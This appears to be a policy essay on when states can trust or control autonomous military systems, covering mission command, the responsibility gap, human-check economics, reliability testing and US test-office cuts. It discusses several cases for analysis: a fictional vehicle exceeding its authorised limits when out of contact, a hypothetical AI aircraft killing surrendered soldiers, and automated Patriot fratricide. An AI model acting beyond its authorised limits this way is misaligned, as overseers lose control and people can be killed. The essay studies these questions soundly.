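# Dependence on automation and the conditions for trusting autonomous technology in national security planning

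## What does a state assume when it depends on an automated system?

Armed forces have handed parts of their work to machines for more than eighty years. The German Zaunkönig torpedo of the Second World War ran straight for 400 metres and then steered itself towards the noise of a ship's propellers. Since 1980 American warships have carried the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that automatically searches for incoming missiles, fires at them and checks whether it has hit, according to the US Navy's *MK 15* (2021). *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) reported that at least 30 states had or were developing defences in which the machine picks the targets while a crew watches. Armed forces also use software to sort surveillance images, look for intruders on networks and recommend targets. US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has now proposed an Autonomous Warfare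 Command, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that guidance on setting it up followed two months later.

A state that acts on an automated system's output assumes either that the system will do what the state wants, or that someone will notice when it does not and step in. Much of the argument over military autonomy is about which of these assumptions holds, for which systems and under what conditions.

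Long before the present wave of AI, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), Muir (1987) and Lee and Moray (1992) treated operators' trust as something that could help explain when people use automation and when they switch it off. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviewed this work and gave examples of both too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. Defence institutions took up the subject in the 2010s. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published a study of autonomy, and the US defence department issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. The older findings apply only partly to autonomous systems and AI. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang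 and Chahal, 2021) found that most research still dealt with conventional automation, and that few US military programmes on autonomy or AI studied trust directly.

### Automation, autonomy and the loop

Automation is the use of a machine, following fixed or learned rules, to do a task that a person would otherwise do. Autonomy is the degree to which a system chooses its own actions, within set limits, without further human input. An autopilot that holds a heading is automated but has almost no autonomy. Phalanx, a ship's missile defence system, is also automated, but in automatic operation it chooses which object to shoot at and when, so it has a good deal of autonomy over that task. It had this autonomy in 1980, without modern AI. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) treats autonomy as a capability and AI as a means of providing it.

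Some definitions of autonomy are narrower. *Trusting machine intelligence* (Mayer, 2023) cites a 2016 military study that reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that learn from experience and are no longer fully predictable. *Trusted autonomous systems in defence* (Krause, 2021) reports that the British defence ministry's definition requires a system to understand "high-level intent and direction". Phalanx would not count as autonomous under either definition. Scharre and Horowitz avoid the dispute by separating three things that the word conflates: how complex the machine is, which task it performs, and what role a person keeps. A mine and a toaster are both simple mechanical devices that work without supervision once set, so the difference in risk comes entirely from the task. For a planner, complexity matters less than how much the system will do before a person can next intervene.

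A human is "in the loop" if the system must wait for a person's approval before acting, "on the loop" if the system acts while a person watches and can step in, and "out of the loop" if nobody can step in. The Pentagon instead uses the terms semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and autonomous weapon systems. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) matches the first two roughly to "in" and "on" the loop. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

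These labels describe how a force uses a machine as much as what the machine can do. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must still decide whether each attack goes ahead. Just Security points out that this puts the operator in the loop. Each label also covers only one decision. Scharre and Horowitz class homing missiles as in-the-loop weapons because a person picked the target, although operators cannot recall some of them after launch.

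### Reliance, dependence and trust

Reliance means acting on a system's output. Dependence is reliance that has gone so far that people can no longer do the task acceptably without the system. A decision-support system is software that makes recommendations, such as a list of targets, and leaves the decision to a person. Officers who compare its list with their own, and sometimes use it, rely on the tool. If their headquarters then takes in more sensor data than its staff could ever read and no longer has the analysts to build a list by hand, it depends on the tool, even if nobody there thinks well of the software. Mayer expects the volume of data alone to push commanders toward dependence, since only machines will be able to process it in time.

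Trust is a person's expectation that a system will do what is wanted when that person cannot fully check its conduct. Lee and See call trust an attitude and reliance a behaviour, and the two can come apart: an operator may trust an aid and still have no time to switch it on. In a rival definition from 1995, the researchers Mayer, Davis and Schoorman made trust a willingness to be vulnerable to another party "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that party". The model in *Trust Us* joins the two, with the attitude weighed against perceived risk to give the willingness. On this model the same confidence in a program might suffice for sorting supply requests and fall well short for choosing targets. (Philosophers dispute whether "trust" is the right word for machines at all; here it means only the expectation.)

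A system is trustworthy if it has the properties that would justify trust, whether or not anyone trusts it. An incident on 2 August 2010 showed how trust and trustworthiness can differ. About 75 minutes after take-off in Maryland, US Navy controllers lost their radio link to an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter. The Navy had programmed it to return to base if that happened, but it flew 32 kilometres the wrong way and entered the restricted airspace around Washington, FlightGlobal (2010) reported, before the operator regained control through another ground station. The Navy blamed a "software anomaly". The helicopter was out of contact for about 20 minutes, according to CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*, and a Navy spokesman said that nothing similar had happened in about 1,000 hours of flight.

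So the controllers relied on a respectable record that misled them, because hours flown with a working link are poor evidence of what an aircraft will do without one. Researchers call trust calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is in the conditions of use, and most of the difficulty is in judging reliability under those particular conditions.

### Why a state needs trust or control

When an automated system's errors can sink a ship or kill the wrong people, a state that acts on the system's output will suffer or cause that damage unless somebody stops the error in time. To keep the damage tolerable, the state must either trust the system to make few errors or believe it has enough control to catch them. Control here means the ability to see what the system is doing and to correct or stop it in time.

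Reliability and supervision can substitute for each other. Let *p* be the chance of a serious error in one use, *c* the share of such errors that people catch in time, and *L* the loss from an error that gets through. The expected loss per use is *p* × (1 − *c*) × *L*. For the same *L*, an unsupervised system that makes a serious error once in 1,000 uses does as much harm on average as one that errs once in 100 uses under supervisors who catch nine errors in ten. This fits Lee and See's remark that trust "supplants supervision when direct observation becomes impractical".

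The formula's values, *p* and *c*, are hard to estimate because both depend on conditions, and one cause can worsen both. UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes how jamming in Ukraine can cut both a drone's link to its operator and its satellite navigation. Errors then become more likely and are less likely to be caught.

A force can hold this expectation by default, without anyone stating it or even being aware of it. Mayer observes that users tend to give a high level of initial trust to AI built deep into radios, sensors and translation tools, perhaps without knowing how much it shapes the information they receive.

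### What control itself depends on

A state may control an automated system to avoid having to trust it, but *Trust and control* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2000) argues that control also requires trust, both in the means of control and in the controller. The paper grants that control and trust exclude each other in a narrow sense, since I need not trust you to the extent that I can check and correct you. *When Monitoring Facilitates Trust* (Gordon, 2022) argues that monitoring can help trust in the thing monitored rather than damage it.

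Controlling a military system starts with its sensors and displays. Scharre and Horowitz describe a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range. With no image of the target, the pilot relies on a computer to identify it, typically from radar, and weighs that identification against the target's height, speed and any reply to an electronic friend-or-foe signal. The pilot decides whether to fire, but almost all the information behind that decision comes from machines. Having authority over a machine is of little use if its instruments are misleading. The crew of Air France flight 447, lost in 2009, could fly the aircraft by hand. But in the journalist William Langewiesche's account, which Mayer summarises, a faulty airspeed indicator left pilots who were used to automated aids unable to understand what the aircraft was doing, and they made one wrong decision after another.

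Remote control also needs a radio link, which can fail even without enemy jamming, including during the dive just before a drone strikes. Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал* reports former Ukrainian drone operator Dmytro Zhluktenko's explanation that steep dives and sharp manoeuvres can break a drone's satellite connection.

Finally, the supervisor has to notice the error and act before it does harm. Scharre and Horowitz concede that the crew of a missile defence system may be too slow to prevent a first wrong engagement, though they can prevent the next. Unlike a distant drone operator, these crews are on the same ship or base as the weapon and can physically shut it down if the software fails, so their control depends on a switch within reach. It seems right to compare forms of control by what they require the state to trust instead of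 the system. The state gains if that thing is simpler and easier to check.

### Relying on a system with neither

A state may also use a system that it doubts and knows it cannot supervise, because every alternative looks worse. Such a state accepts damage from the system to avoid a greater loss. This does not refute the argument for trust or control, which concerned a user who wants to keep the damage tolerable.

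This kind of reasoning has entered American doctrine, at least as a forecast. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes the Pentagon's April 2026 revision of its principles for choosing targets, which Bloomberg obtained. Under current practice a human initiates actions. The revised text envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would move the human from in the loop to on the loop. It adds that the speed of war and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Neither is a reason to think that such systems would make few errors or that anyone could stop them. The doctrine does warn elsewhere of serious moral and legal dilemmas, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

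Ukraine faces the same pressure more immediately, because a drone that cannot fly on without its link may be lost. An expert interviewed by UNN warned that a drone sent 200 kilometres on its own could develop a fault on the way and endanger friendly troops or civilians. Many Ukrainian units accept a narrower risk, trusting the software only for the last stretch of the flight. Dnes.bg reports that the operator picks the target and marks it for the drone's camera, and the software keeps the drone heading towards it if the signal drops.

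The table sets out the four combinations.

| | People can see and stop the system in time | People cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Users expect few errors | A ship's missile defence, with the crew watching and able to halt it | A homing missile that nobody can recall after launch |
| Users do not count on few errors | A drone that finds a target but waits for its operator's approval, as Anduril's chief executive described the Altius | A fully autonomous system that a state adopts because rivals are advancing (a possibility in the 2026 US doctrine, with no confirmed case) |

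A system can move from one cell of this table to another during a single flight. An operator can control a drone over a good radio link, but loses that control when the link is jammed. If the force approved the drone because an operator would supervise it, and never established how well it performs alone, jamming moves it from the lower left of the table to the lower right without anyone deciding that it should.

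### How the US government defines the properties it wants

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, sets American policy on AI in the military and intelligence agencies and orders an update of Directive 3000.09. It does not define trust. It requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines each property:

- Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions.
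- Robustness is the ability to keep up a level of performance in varied circumstances, including some outside the intended operating conditions.
- Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives.
- Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to take corrective action as needed.

Reliability and robustness belong under trust, since they are reasons to expect few errors. Controllability is the same as control, except that its definition omits the words "in time", and a missile defence crew has control only if it can act in time. Steerability could belong under either trust or control, because its definition fits both a developer shaping a model's behaviour before delivery and an operator reshaping it in the field. The first gives users a reason to trust the model, and the second is a form of control.

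When the Fire Scout helicopter lost its link during the 2010 flight, it failed under a condition the Navy had planned for, so the failure was one of reliability rather than robustness. The helicopter was also uncontrollable for about 20 minutes.

The White House requires all four properties, and so asks for both trust and control. The definitions set no level for any of them, and the memorandum doesn't rank them for cases where an agency can have one only at the expense of another, such as a drone that must either wait for a signal or act without it. The memorandum also allows an agency to keep, for up to a year, a supplier that has repeatedly breached the policy if "operational imperatives" call for it.

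## Can a commander trust a machine as one trusts a subordinate?

Armies face the same choice between trust and control when they give orders to people, and most Western armies favour trust, at least in their written doctrine. In April 1864, during the American Civil War, Ulysses S. Grant wrote to his subordinate William T. Sherman, telling him to break up the Confederate army under Joseph Johnston and damage the enemy's resources as far inland as he could. Grant set out no plan of campaign but left Sherman "free to execute it in your own way" and asked to see his plan, which Sherman sent in a letter dated six days later. The U.S. Army's 2019 manual on command, *ADP 6-0*, reprints the letters to illustrate mission command, in which a commander states an operation's purpose and intended result and leaves the method to the subordinate.

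The manual's practical reason for this is that no commander has enough knowledge or time to make every important decision in a battle, and the officer on the spot often sees more. The commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose, lets that officer drop an order that no longer fits the situation and still pursue the purpose. Trust replaces close supervision. It builds slowly through shared experience and rests on competence, character and commitment. Commanders may delegate authority, but they remain responsible for what their subordinates do with it.

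### The case for extending mission command to machines

C4ISRNET's *One key to artificial intelligence on the battlefield* (2019) reported that Ben Jensen, a professor at the Marine Corps University, called mission command "a management of trust" and asked whether it could survive handing decisions to algorithms. Some military authors think it can, and that it should apply to machines. In *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020), US Air Force major Curtis Michael argued that mission command suits such weapons because its principles keep the commander as the final decision-maker and let risk determine how much freedom a weapon gets. On this view, a weapon that works close to a person needs less testing than one that nobody can guide after release.

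In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) want "meaningful human command" to replace "meaningful human control", the usual phrase in international debate for a person's direct oversight of a weapon and power to intervene. Direct control needs a continuous link, which an enemy can jam, and it slows the machine to its supervisor's speed. They argue that command avoids both problems and matches the way armed forces already assign responsibility.

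They illustrate this with a fictional mission. A commander orders an uncrewed ground vehicle to carry an unconscious soldier to a field hospital, staying hidden and avoiding substantial delay. The vehicle repeats the mission back, names its route and sets off. It raises more dust than expected, so it slows down. This adds 2–3% to the journey, which is within its authority. Then a fallen tree blocks the track. A detour would add 7%, more than the commander allowed, so the vehicle sends a message, but the message does not get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves once contact returns.

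In 2020 the security analyst Robert Bunker judged that machines could accept risk, could not take part in mutual trust, and could only partly meet four other principles: shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative. Hepworth and colleagues conclude that machines can meet all four, with qualifications for shared understanding and disciplined initiative, but still cannot take part in mutual trust. Their more favorable ratings deserve caution because the vehicle is fictional and they wrote the scenario in which it succeeds. They concede that a real vehicle would need the intent and constraints in a form that a machine can act on, and that researchers have neither defined nor measured a machine's side of shared understanding.

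AI could also damage mission command between human commanders and their subordinates. Air University's *Mission Command*, a collection of research summaries, includes a warning that senior commanders who see everything their subordinates see may start making the subordinates' decisions.

### Understanding what the commander wants

An order never lists everything the commander cares about. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier imagines a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and starts painting it. The babysitter means well but is untrustworthy as a babysitter, because normal people can tell from unstated cues where their discretion ends. The vehicle in the story overstepped an explicit limit and happened to be right. A human driver might have done the same, and the Prussian tradition behind mission command expected officers to depart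 from orders that no longer fit the situation. But the driver would have a general sense of what matters to the commander, and would know that a worsening patient or a village on the new route might change the right decision. The vehicle has only the priorities that someone encoded. It also acts with more freedom when its link fails, so an enemy could trigger that freedom by jamming the link.

In 2020, Michael worried about guidance that nobody could easily program, and preferred a person's acknowledgement of an order to "a blinking green light". A language model can accept orders in ordinary words, restate them in different ones, and ask what the commander would want if the track were blocked. The objection that machines cannot take in a stated intent at all is therefore much less convincing. But a commander needs evidence that the machine will act on the intent when the situation changes,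 and a fluent restatement is weak evidence of that. Hepworth and colleagues complain that some research on machine understanding assesses it through conversation with a language model, while other work confuses it with explainability. They suggest instead encoding roles, effects and constraints in a formal vocabulary, which is less flexible than ordinary language but presumably easier to check. A machine can have a working grasp of intent, but how far that grasp extends beyond familiar situations is an open question.

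### A record and a shared training

A machine can have a record of past conduct, and in one respect its record is better than a person's. Vehicles that run the same software should behave alike, so a unit that receives a new vehicle can draw on the history of the whole fleet. Michael draws on research on small military teams to distinguish trust in a known individual, which grows through repeated dealings, from trust in someone as a member of a known group, such as a profession. Commanders fall back on trust in the group when heavy fighting reshuffles units and strangers must work together. A familiar model of machine could earn trust in much the same way. A software update weakens the case for trust, because the record belongs to the old version. The record also covers only the conditions in which the machine has operated, as the Fire Scout's controllers discovered when their link failed.

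Soldiers can also train beside a machine until they know how it behaves. Michael reports a US Air Force recommendation that people and autonomous systems train together on varied missions, in normal and degraded conditions. Training together does more to build trust between people, since under the U.S. Army manual soldiers are expected to trust leaders who share hardship and danger with them. A machine has no life to risk, and Bunker writes in a paper published by the Association of the United States Army (AUSA) that machines do not understand "honor, integrity or self-sacrifice".

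The manual wants subordinates to trust their commanders partly because people take more initiative when they expect their commanders to support the outcome. A machine's inability to trust its commander matters less in this respect, because its design determines how much initiative it takes.

### Refusing an unlawful order

Soldiers have a duty to refuse a clearly unlawful order, which protects both the victims and the state from the state's own officers. Michael argues that a weapon far from human oversight would need the laws of war in its programming, the logic to judge whether an attack is legal, and sensors good enough to assess harm to bystanders. Such a weapon could hold its fire, and developers already train language models to decline some requests.

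But the people who control the software can remove a refusal of this kind. An officer who wants prisoners killed has to find soldiers willing to do it, while an officer using machines has to get the restriction removed, which might take one technician. A built-in refusal is worth having as a guard against mistakes, but its protection against criminal orders is only as strong as the rules on who may change the software. Also, when a weapon unexpectedly does not fire, the commander may not know whether it has detected a legal problem or malfunctioned.

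### Betrayal and disappointment

Baier also explains why many philosophers resist speaking of trust in machines. For her, trust is reliance on another person's good will, which is why that person can betray it. Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, he might have disappointed them, but he would not have betrayed them, because they were relying on his habits and not on his good will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* makes the same point with an alarm clock, whose owner may feel disappointed when it breaks but has no reason to feel betrayed.

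On Baier's view, nobody can trust a drone, because it has no good will towards anyone, and a commander who claims to trust one is describing reliance. *Trust in AI*, from the British defence institute RUSI, defines trust in AI as holding certain expectations of its behaviour, without reference to intention or morality. Baier would call that reliance too. Critics of her account object that people seem to trust strangers without presuming their good will, and that a confidence trickster relies on a victim's good will without trusting the victim. Some theorists treat trust as a judgement that the risk of relying on someone is low, and by that definition a commander could trust a machine.

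The distinction matters to a commander, whatever word one prefers, because good will covers cases that nobody foresaw. Grant could expect Sherman to respond sensibly to an event that neither letter mentioned, because Sherman also wanted to win the war. Kant's neighbours knew only what he did on ordinary days. Mission command exists for events that the plan missed, so it depends on good will, which machines lack. A developer can try to substitute for it by building a system that keeps pursuing the right objective in unfamiliar conditions, but someone then has to show that the system does so.

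### Trust in the people behind the machine

One reply is that trust in a machine is really trust in the people who made, tested and deployed it. Those people can have good will, and they can also betray someone, as when a manufacturer hides a known fault from a pilot. Michael raises this idea when discussing updates, which bring a third party into the relationship because a soldier who trusts the updated machine may also be trusting its designers.

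In *The Devil You Know*, US Navy officers Clark and McLemore (2019) want trained military operators, not vendors, to be responsible for certifying what a system can do and under what conditions. Another naval officer, Montgomery (2019), argues in *Trust in the Machine* that the defence department's standing with its own personnel and with society depends partly on whether people understand how accountability differs between a machine and a human.

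This seems the most accurate account of what happens when soldiers switch on equipment they have never examined. It also makes their trust harder to justify, because they now need grounds for confidence in a contractor, a test organisation and a headquarters, each with its own interests. Good will is also not enough. The Fire Scout's makers presumably wanted it to return to base when the link failed, but it did not. With software that learns, even honest and careful makers may not know what it will do in a new situation. Their good will then gives the commander little help in such situations, which are the ones mission command is for.

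### Who answers for what the machine does?

Soldiers know that they may face punishment, which gives a commander one more reason to trust them and gives the people they wrong someone to hold to account. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues that sufficiently autonomous weapons would leave nobody to hold to account, a problem now known as the responsibility gap. He imagines an aircraft directed by AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. It has not malfunctioned. It may have calculated, for example, that guarding prisoners would cost too much. His argument has five steps:

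1. A war can be just only if someone can fairly bear responsibility for the deaths in it. We owe enemies that much respect, and rules against attacking civilians need someone to apply to. Accidents happen, but a weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible is impermissible.
2. The programmers are not responsible unless they were negligent. They may have warned the buyers of the risk, and a system that learns can make choices that they could neither predict nor control.
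3. The commander is not responsible either, because orders influence such a machine without determining what it does. The more it chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to blame the officer who sent it.
4. The machine cannot be responsible. Responsibility implies liability to punishment, punishment requires suffering, and no machine in prospect could suffer in a way that would satisfy a victim's family.
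5. So nobody is responsible, and using the weapon is unethical.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers, who have enough autonomy to escape their commanders' control but too little to be held responsible for what they do. He concedes that an army could assign the blame to the commanding officer, but this would sometimes punish officers for things they could not control. Requiring human approval for each attack would avoid the problem only for a time, since the pressures that favour autonomous weapons also favour dropping that requirement. He accepts that the weapons of 2007 still resembled long-range artillery, where whoever orders the fire is responsible even if a shell lands in the wrong place.

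Military authors reject the premise that commanders cannot answer for choices they do not determine. Under Army doctrine, commanders already answer for their subordinates' choices. Clark and McLemore cite the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Army was running the batteries in an automated mode, and the shootings of friendly aircraft ended after it began requiring a person's order to fire. Clark and McLemore conclude that people must answer for the systems they oversee. After any accident, they would ask whether the system was suitable, whether its users employed it correctly, and whether it did something unexpected. Hepworth and colleagues add that a chain of responsibility always exists because human decisions always precede a weapon's deployment.

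Sparrow disputes that anyone in such a chain can fairly be blamed for a particular killing, and the chain's existence does not prove him wrong. When a soldier murders prisoners, the soldier is guilty and the commander may also have to answer for it. If a machine did the killing, the commander might have to answer alone. Still, the commander controlled the decision to deploy it, and deploying a weapon known to be erratic is reckless. If tests have established how often the weapon errs and in what conditions, the commander knowingly accepts that risk, much as with artillery. Sparrow objects that a weapon that chooses its targets is more than an unpredictable shell, but he admits that the sense in which it could choose otherwise remains "somewhat mysterious".

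The remaining case is a weapon that kills unlawfully even though good evidence showed it to be safe. Under Sparrow's own first premise, such cases are acceptable if they are rare. Whether a commander can fairly answer for a machine therefore depends largely on how much anyone could have learned about its behaviour before it was deployed.

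## How reliable must a system be to be used unchecked, and can tests show it?

No useful system is free of errors, so a force has to decide how many it can accept before it assigns someone to check each output. The earlier formula for expected loss ignored the time that checking takes and the correct answers that checkers sometimes reject.

### When a check pays for itself

Suppose that software identifies vehicles in aerial images, and that staff act on every identification unless a checker rejects it. Whether the checker is worth having depends on six quantities:

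- *r*, the chance that an output is right
- *L*, the loss from acting on a wrong one
- *d*, the chance that the check catches a wrong output
- *k*, the cost of making the check
- *f*, the chance that the checker rejects a right output
- *M*, the loss from that rejection, such as a delay or a missed target

On average a check prevents a loss of (1 − *r*)*dL*. It costs *k* for the checker's time and *rfM* for the correct outputs that the checker rejects. So checking pays when

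(1 − *r*)*dL* > *k* + *rfM*

The table uses invented values, purely for illustration: *r* = 0.98, *L* = 100, *k* = 0.2, *f* = 0.1 and *M* = 2.

| | Errors that get through | Checker's time | Right outputs rejected | Expected cost per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Careful check (*d* = 0.5) | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Hurried check (*d* = 0.1) | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.2 |

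With these values, a check must catch about one error in five to be worth making, and the hurried check catches fewer. It would presumably take less time than the careful one, but even if it took no time, its benefit would barely offset the harm of rejecting one correct output in ten. Since *d* tends to fall as decisions speed up, an official who adds a human check to a fast process may gain very little safety in return for the delay and the wrongly rejected outputs.

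The inequality also gives the reliability a system needs to go unchecked. If a careful check is available and a mistake carries a loss of 100, unchecked use is better only when fewer than about 1 output in 125 is wrong. If the loss is 10,000, as it might be when the output is a missile target, the threshold falls to about 1 in 12,500. Judging whether a system that is "98% accurate" is good enough therefore requires an estimate of the loss from its mistakes.

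The model averages over outputs that may differ greatly in reliability. Suppose nine images in ten are clear and the software gets 99.5% of them right, while the rest are hazy and it gets 84.5% of those right. Overall it is still 98% accurate. Carefully checking only the hazy images brings the expected cost to about 1.3, slightly less than checking everything, provided someone can tell in advance which images are doubtful. The model also treats one loss of 10,000 as equal to a hundred losses of 100, which few governments would accept if the single loss were an airliner.

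### How many trials it takes

The reasoning above assumes that *r* is known, but a tester has to estimate it from trials. The best possible result is a run with no failures.

The chance of a failure in one trial is *p* = 1 − *r*. If the trials are independent, the chance of a run of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that would still produce such a run 5% of the time, the tester sets (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

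After *n* trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. The 95% describes the procedure. A system with a higher failure rate would complete *n* trials without a failure less than one time in twenty.

Showing a failure rate under 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 clean trials. If one trial fails, the number rises to about 4,700. The threshold of 1 in 125 from the example above takes about 375 clean trials, and the threshold of 1 in 12,500 takes about 37,500. A test team can run 37,500 labelled images through a classifier quickly and cheaply, but no force will fire that many missiles, so live trials alone will never supply this kind of evidence for expensive weapons. Testers have to add simulation and what engineers know about the components, and then show that the simulation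 resembles the real thing.

### What a clean record leaves out

The rule of three works only if the trials are a fair sample of use. For the Fire Scout helicopter, only earlier link losses were relevant trials, so its 1,000 or so hours without a similar fault don't establish a failure rate below about one in 330 hours. If it had lost its link ten times (an invented number) and returned every time, that record would still have been consistent with a failure in one link loss out of four.

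Small gaps in test coverage greatly weaken any guarantee of reliability. Suppose that 3,000 clean trials cover only 95% of the conditions in which a force will use a system. The trials give no information about the other 5%, where the system might fail every time. Testers can then guarantee only that the overall failure rate is no more than about 5%, some fifty times the limit that the tests seemed to show.

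In *Trust or Bust*, Cools and Maathuis (2024) reviewed 45 studies of autonomous weapons and concluded that nobody can fully assure the weapons' reliability in operations, because subsystems interact unpredictably and military operations bring unexpected situations. They also call AI systems "brittle", meaning that they can fail at tasks slightly different from those they were designed for. AI copes with far more variety now than it did when the studies were published, in 2023 or earlier, but a better model does not help with an interaction between radio, sensor and software that never occurred in trials.

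An enemy makes reliability harder to test by looking for conditions in which the system fails. Bad weather occurs with some natural frequency, but an enemy who finds a camouflage pattern that a classifier misidentifies will use it every time. The relevant failure rate is the rate in the worst conditions the enemy can arrange, and an average over past trials is a poor estimate of it. If a whole fleet runs the same software, a trick that works against one system will work against all of them.

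Strictly speaking, a software update sets *n* back to zero. With conventional code, engineers can often avoid starting over by working out which functions a change affects and retesting those. Retraining a learned model, however, can change its behaviour anywhere, and a new version that performs better on average may fail on cases that the old one handled. A force at war then has to choose between a new version with almost no record and an old version whose record becomes less relevant as the enemy adapts to it.

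### Testing a learned system step by step

Governments call the necessary checks TEVV, for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Testing produces data on how a system behaves, and evaluation means judging whether that behaviour is good enough. Verification establishes whether the system meets its written specification, and validation establishes whether a system that meets it does what its users need in the field.

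Machine learning mostly disrupts verification. Engineers can compare conventional code with its specification, and for some properties they can prove that the two agree. *Trust equals less death* (Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard, 2024), an interview study of British defence, points out that formal proof requires a clear-cut statement of the desired properties. Nobody can write such a statement for "looks like an ambulance", so developers train a model on examples instead. They can still verify the conventional software around the model, such as a rule that blocks weapon release outside a set area, but they depend on trials for the model itself.

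For target-recognition software on a drone, the work would run roughly like this:

1. Users and testers define the task, the conditions of use and the highest tolerable rate for each kind of error. Mistaking an ambulance for a tank needs a far lower limit than mistaking a tank for an ambulance.
2. They examine the data. The training images have to cover the conditions of use and carry correct labels. The test images should come from other places and other days, because a model can do well on near-copies of its training images without having learned much.
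3. They run the model on the test images and break the results down by weather, range and type of vehicle, since a good average can hide a bad subgroup. They also compare the confidence that the model reports with how often it is right, because operators will use that confidence to decide what to check.
4. A red team, playing the enemy, tries to fool the model with decoys, camouflage and interference.
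5. Engineers install the model in the aircraft with its real sensors, radio link and displays, and test the whole, first in simulation and then in flight. Parts that each passed alone may fail together.
6. Ordinary troops use the drone in a realistic operation against an opposing force, while testers who do not answer to the programme's managers observe. This is operational testing. It can measure how well people catch the system's errors (*d* and *f* in the model above) as well as how often the system makes them.
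7. Officials approve the drone for use within stated limits, and units report failures. An update, or a move to a new theatre, sends the system back to an earlier step.

The United States has no settled public version of these steps for AI in national security. In June 2026 the White House gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standardised TEVV methods. It provided for publishing them only "where appropriate", so some may stay classified.

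### What an assurance case adds

An assurance case is a written argument for why a system's test results justify using it, which the results do not show by themselves. It breaks one overall claim into smaller ones and gives the evidence and assumptions behind each.

The claim that a drone that loses its link will fly home without entering civil airspace at least 999 times in 1,000 depends on several others. The drone must detect the loss and be able to navigate without its operator, and possibly without satellites. The trials must have covered the kinds of link loss that happen in service, including jamming. The software in use must also be the version that was tested. If any of these claims is false, even 3,000 trials without a failure are weak evidence. Writing the argument down lets a reviewer see that nobody has any evidence about jamming, for example, or that last month's update has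 made the results out of date.

The main weakness of an assurance case is that the people who write it usually want the system approved. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case (an assurance case about safety) had missed the key dangers. The people involved had widely assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. An assurance case needs a reviewer who is competent to find its gaps and has nothing to lose by pointing them out.

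### American test capacity since 2025

The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress established in 1983, does much of that job in the US defence department. It oversees operational tests of major weapons and reports the results to Congress. Congress gave it responsibility for live-fire testing in 1986, after Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley armoured vehicle, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

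On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut functions that he considered redundant or that the law did not require. Military Times (2025) reported that the office would be limited to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reported that it had 126 civilian posts before the order, 106 of them filled. Hegseth expected the cuts to save $300 million a year.

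The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the results in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). By January 2026 the number of civilian posts had recovered to 45, but unevenly. The cyber team had nine posts, compared with ten before the order, while the land warfare team had five, compared with 19. The list of programmes under the office's oversight also shrank, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some programmes left the list because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them, and others because the office decided they no longer needed oversight.

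The officials who assess individual weapons told GAO that they were each now responsible for more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both, and that this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortfalls. The office also temporarily lost the support of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that manages its test data. CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office* reported that the institute had received a notice ending all its work for the office. GAO found that the stoppage disrupted access to test data for about two months.

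Programmes built for speed get the least oversight. The Pentagon's "middle tier" of acquisition lets programmes skip some of the usual steps to reach troops sooner. Military Times (2026) reported that the Pentagon's test office received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of these programmes, but that its oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 by February 2026. Some of the office's staff fear that the armed services could use the middle tier to avoid operational and live-fire tests. New drones and software seem well suited to this route.

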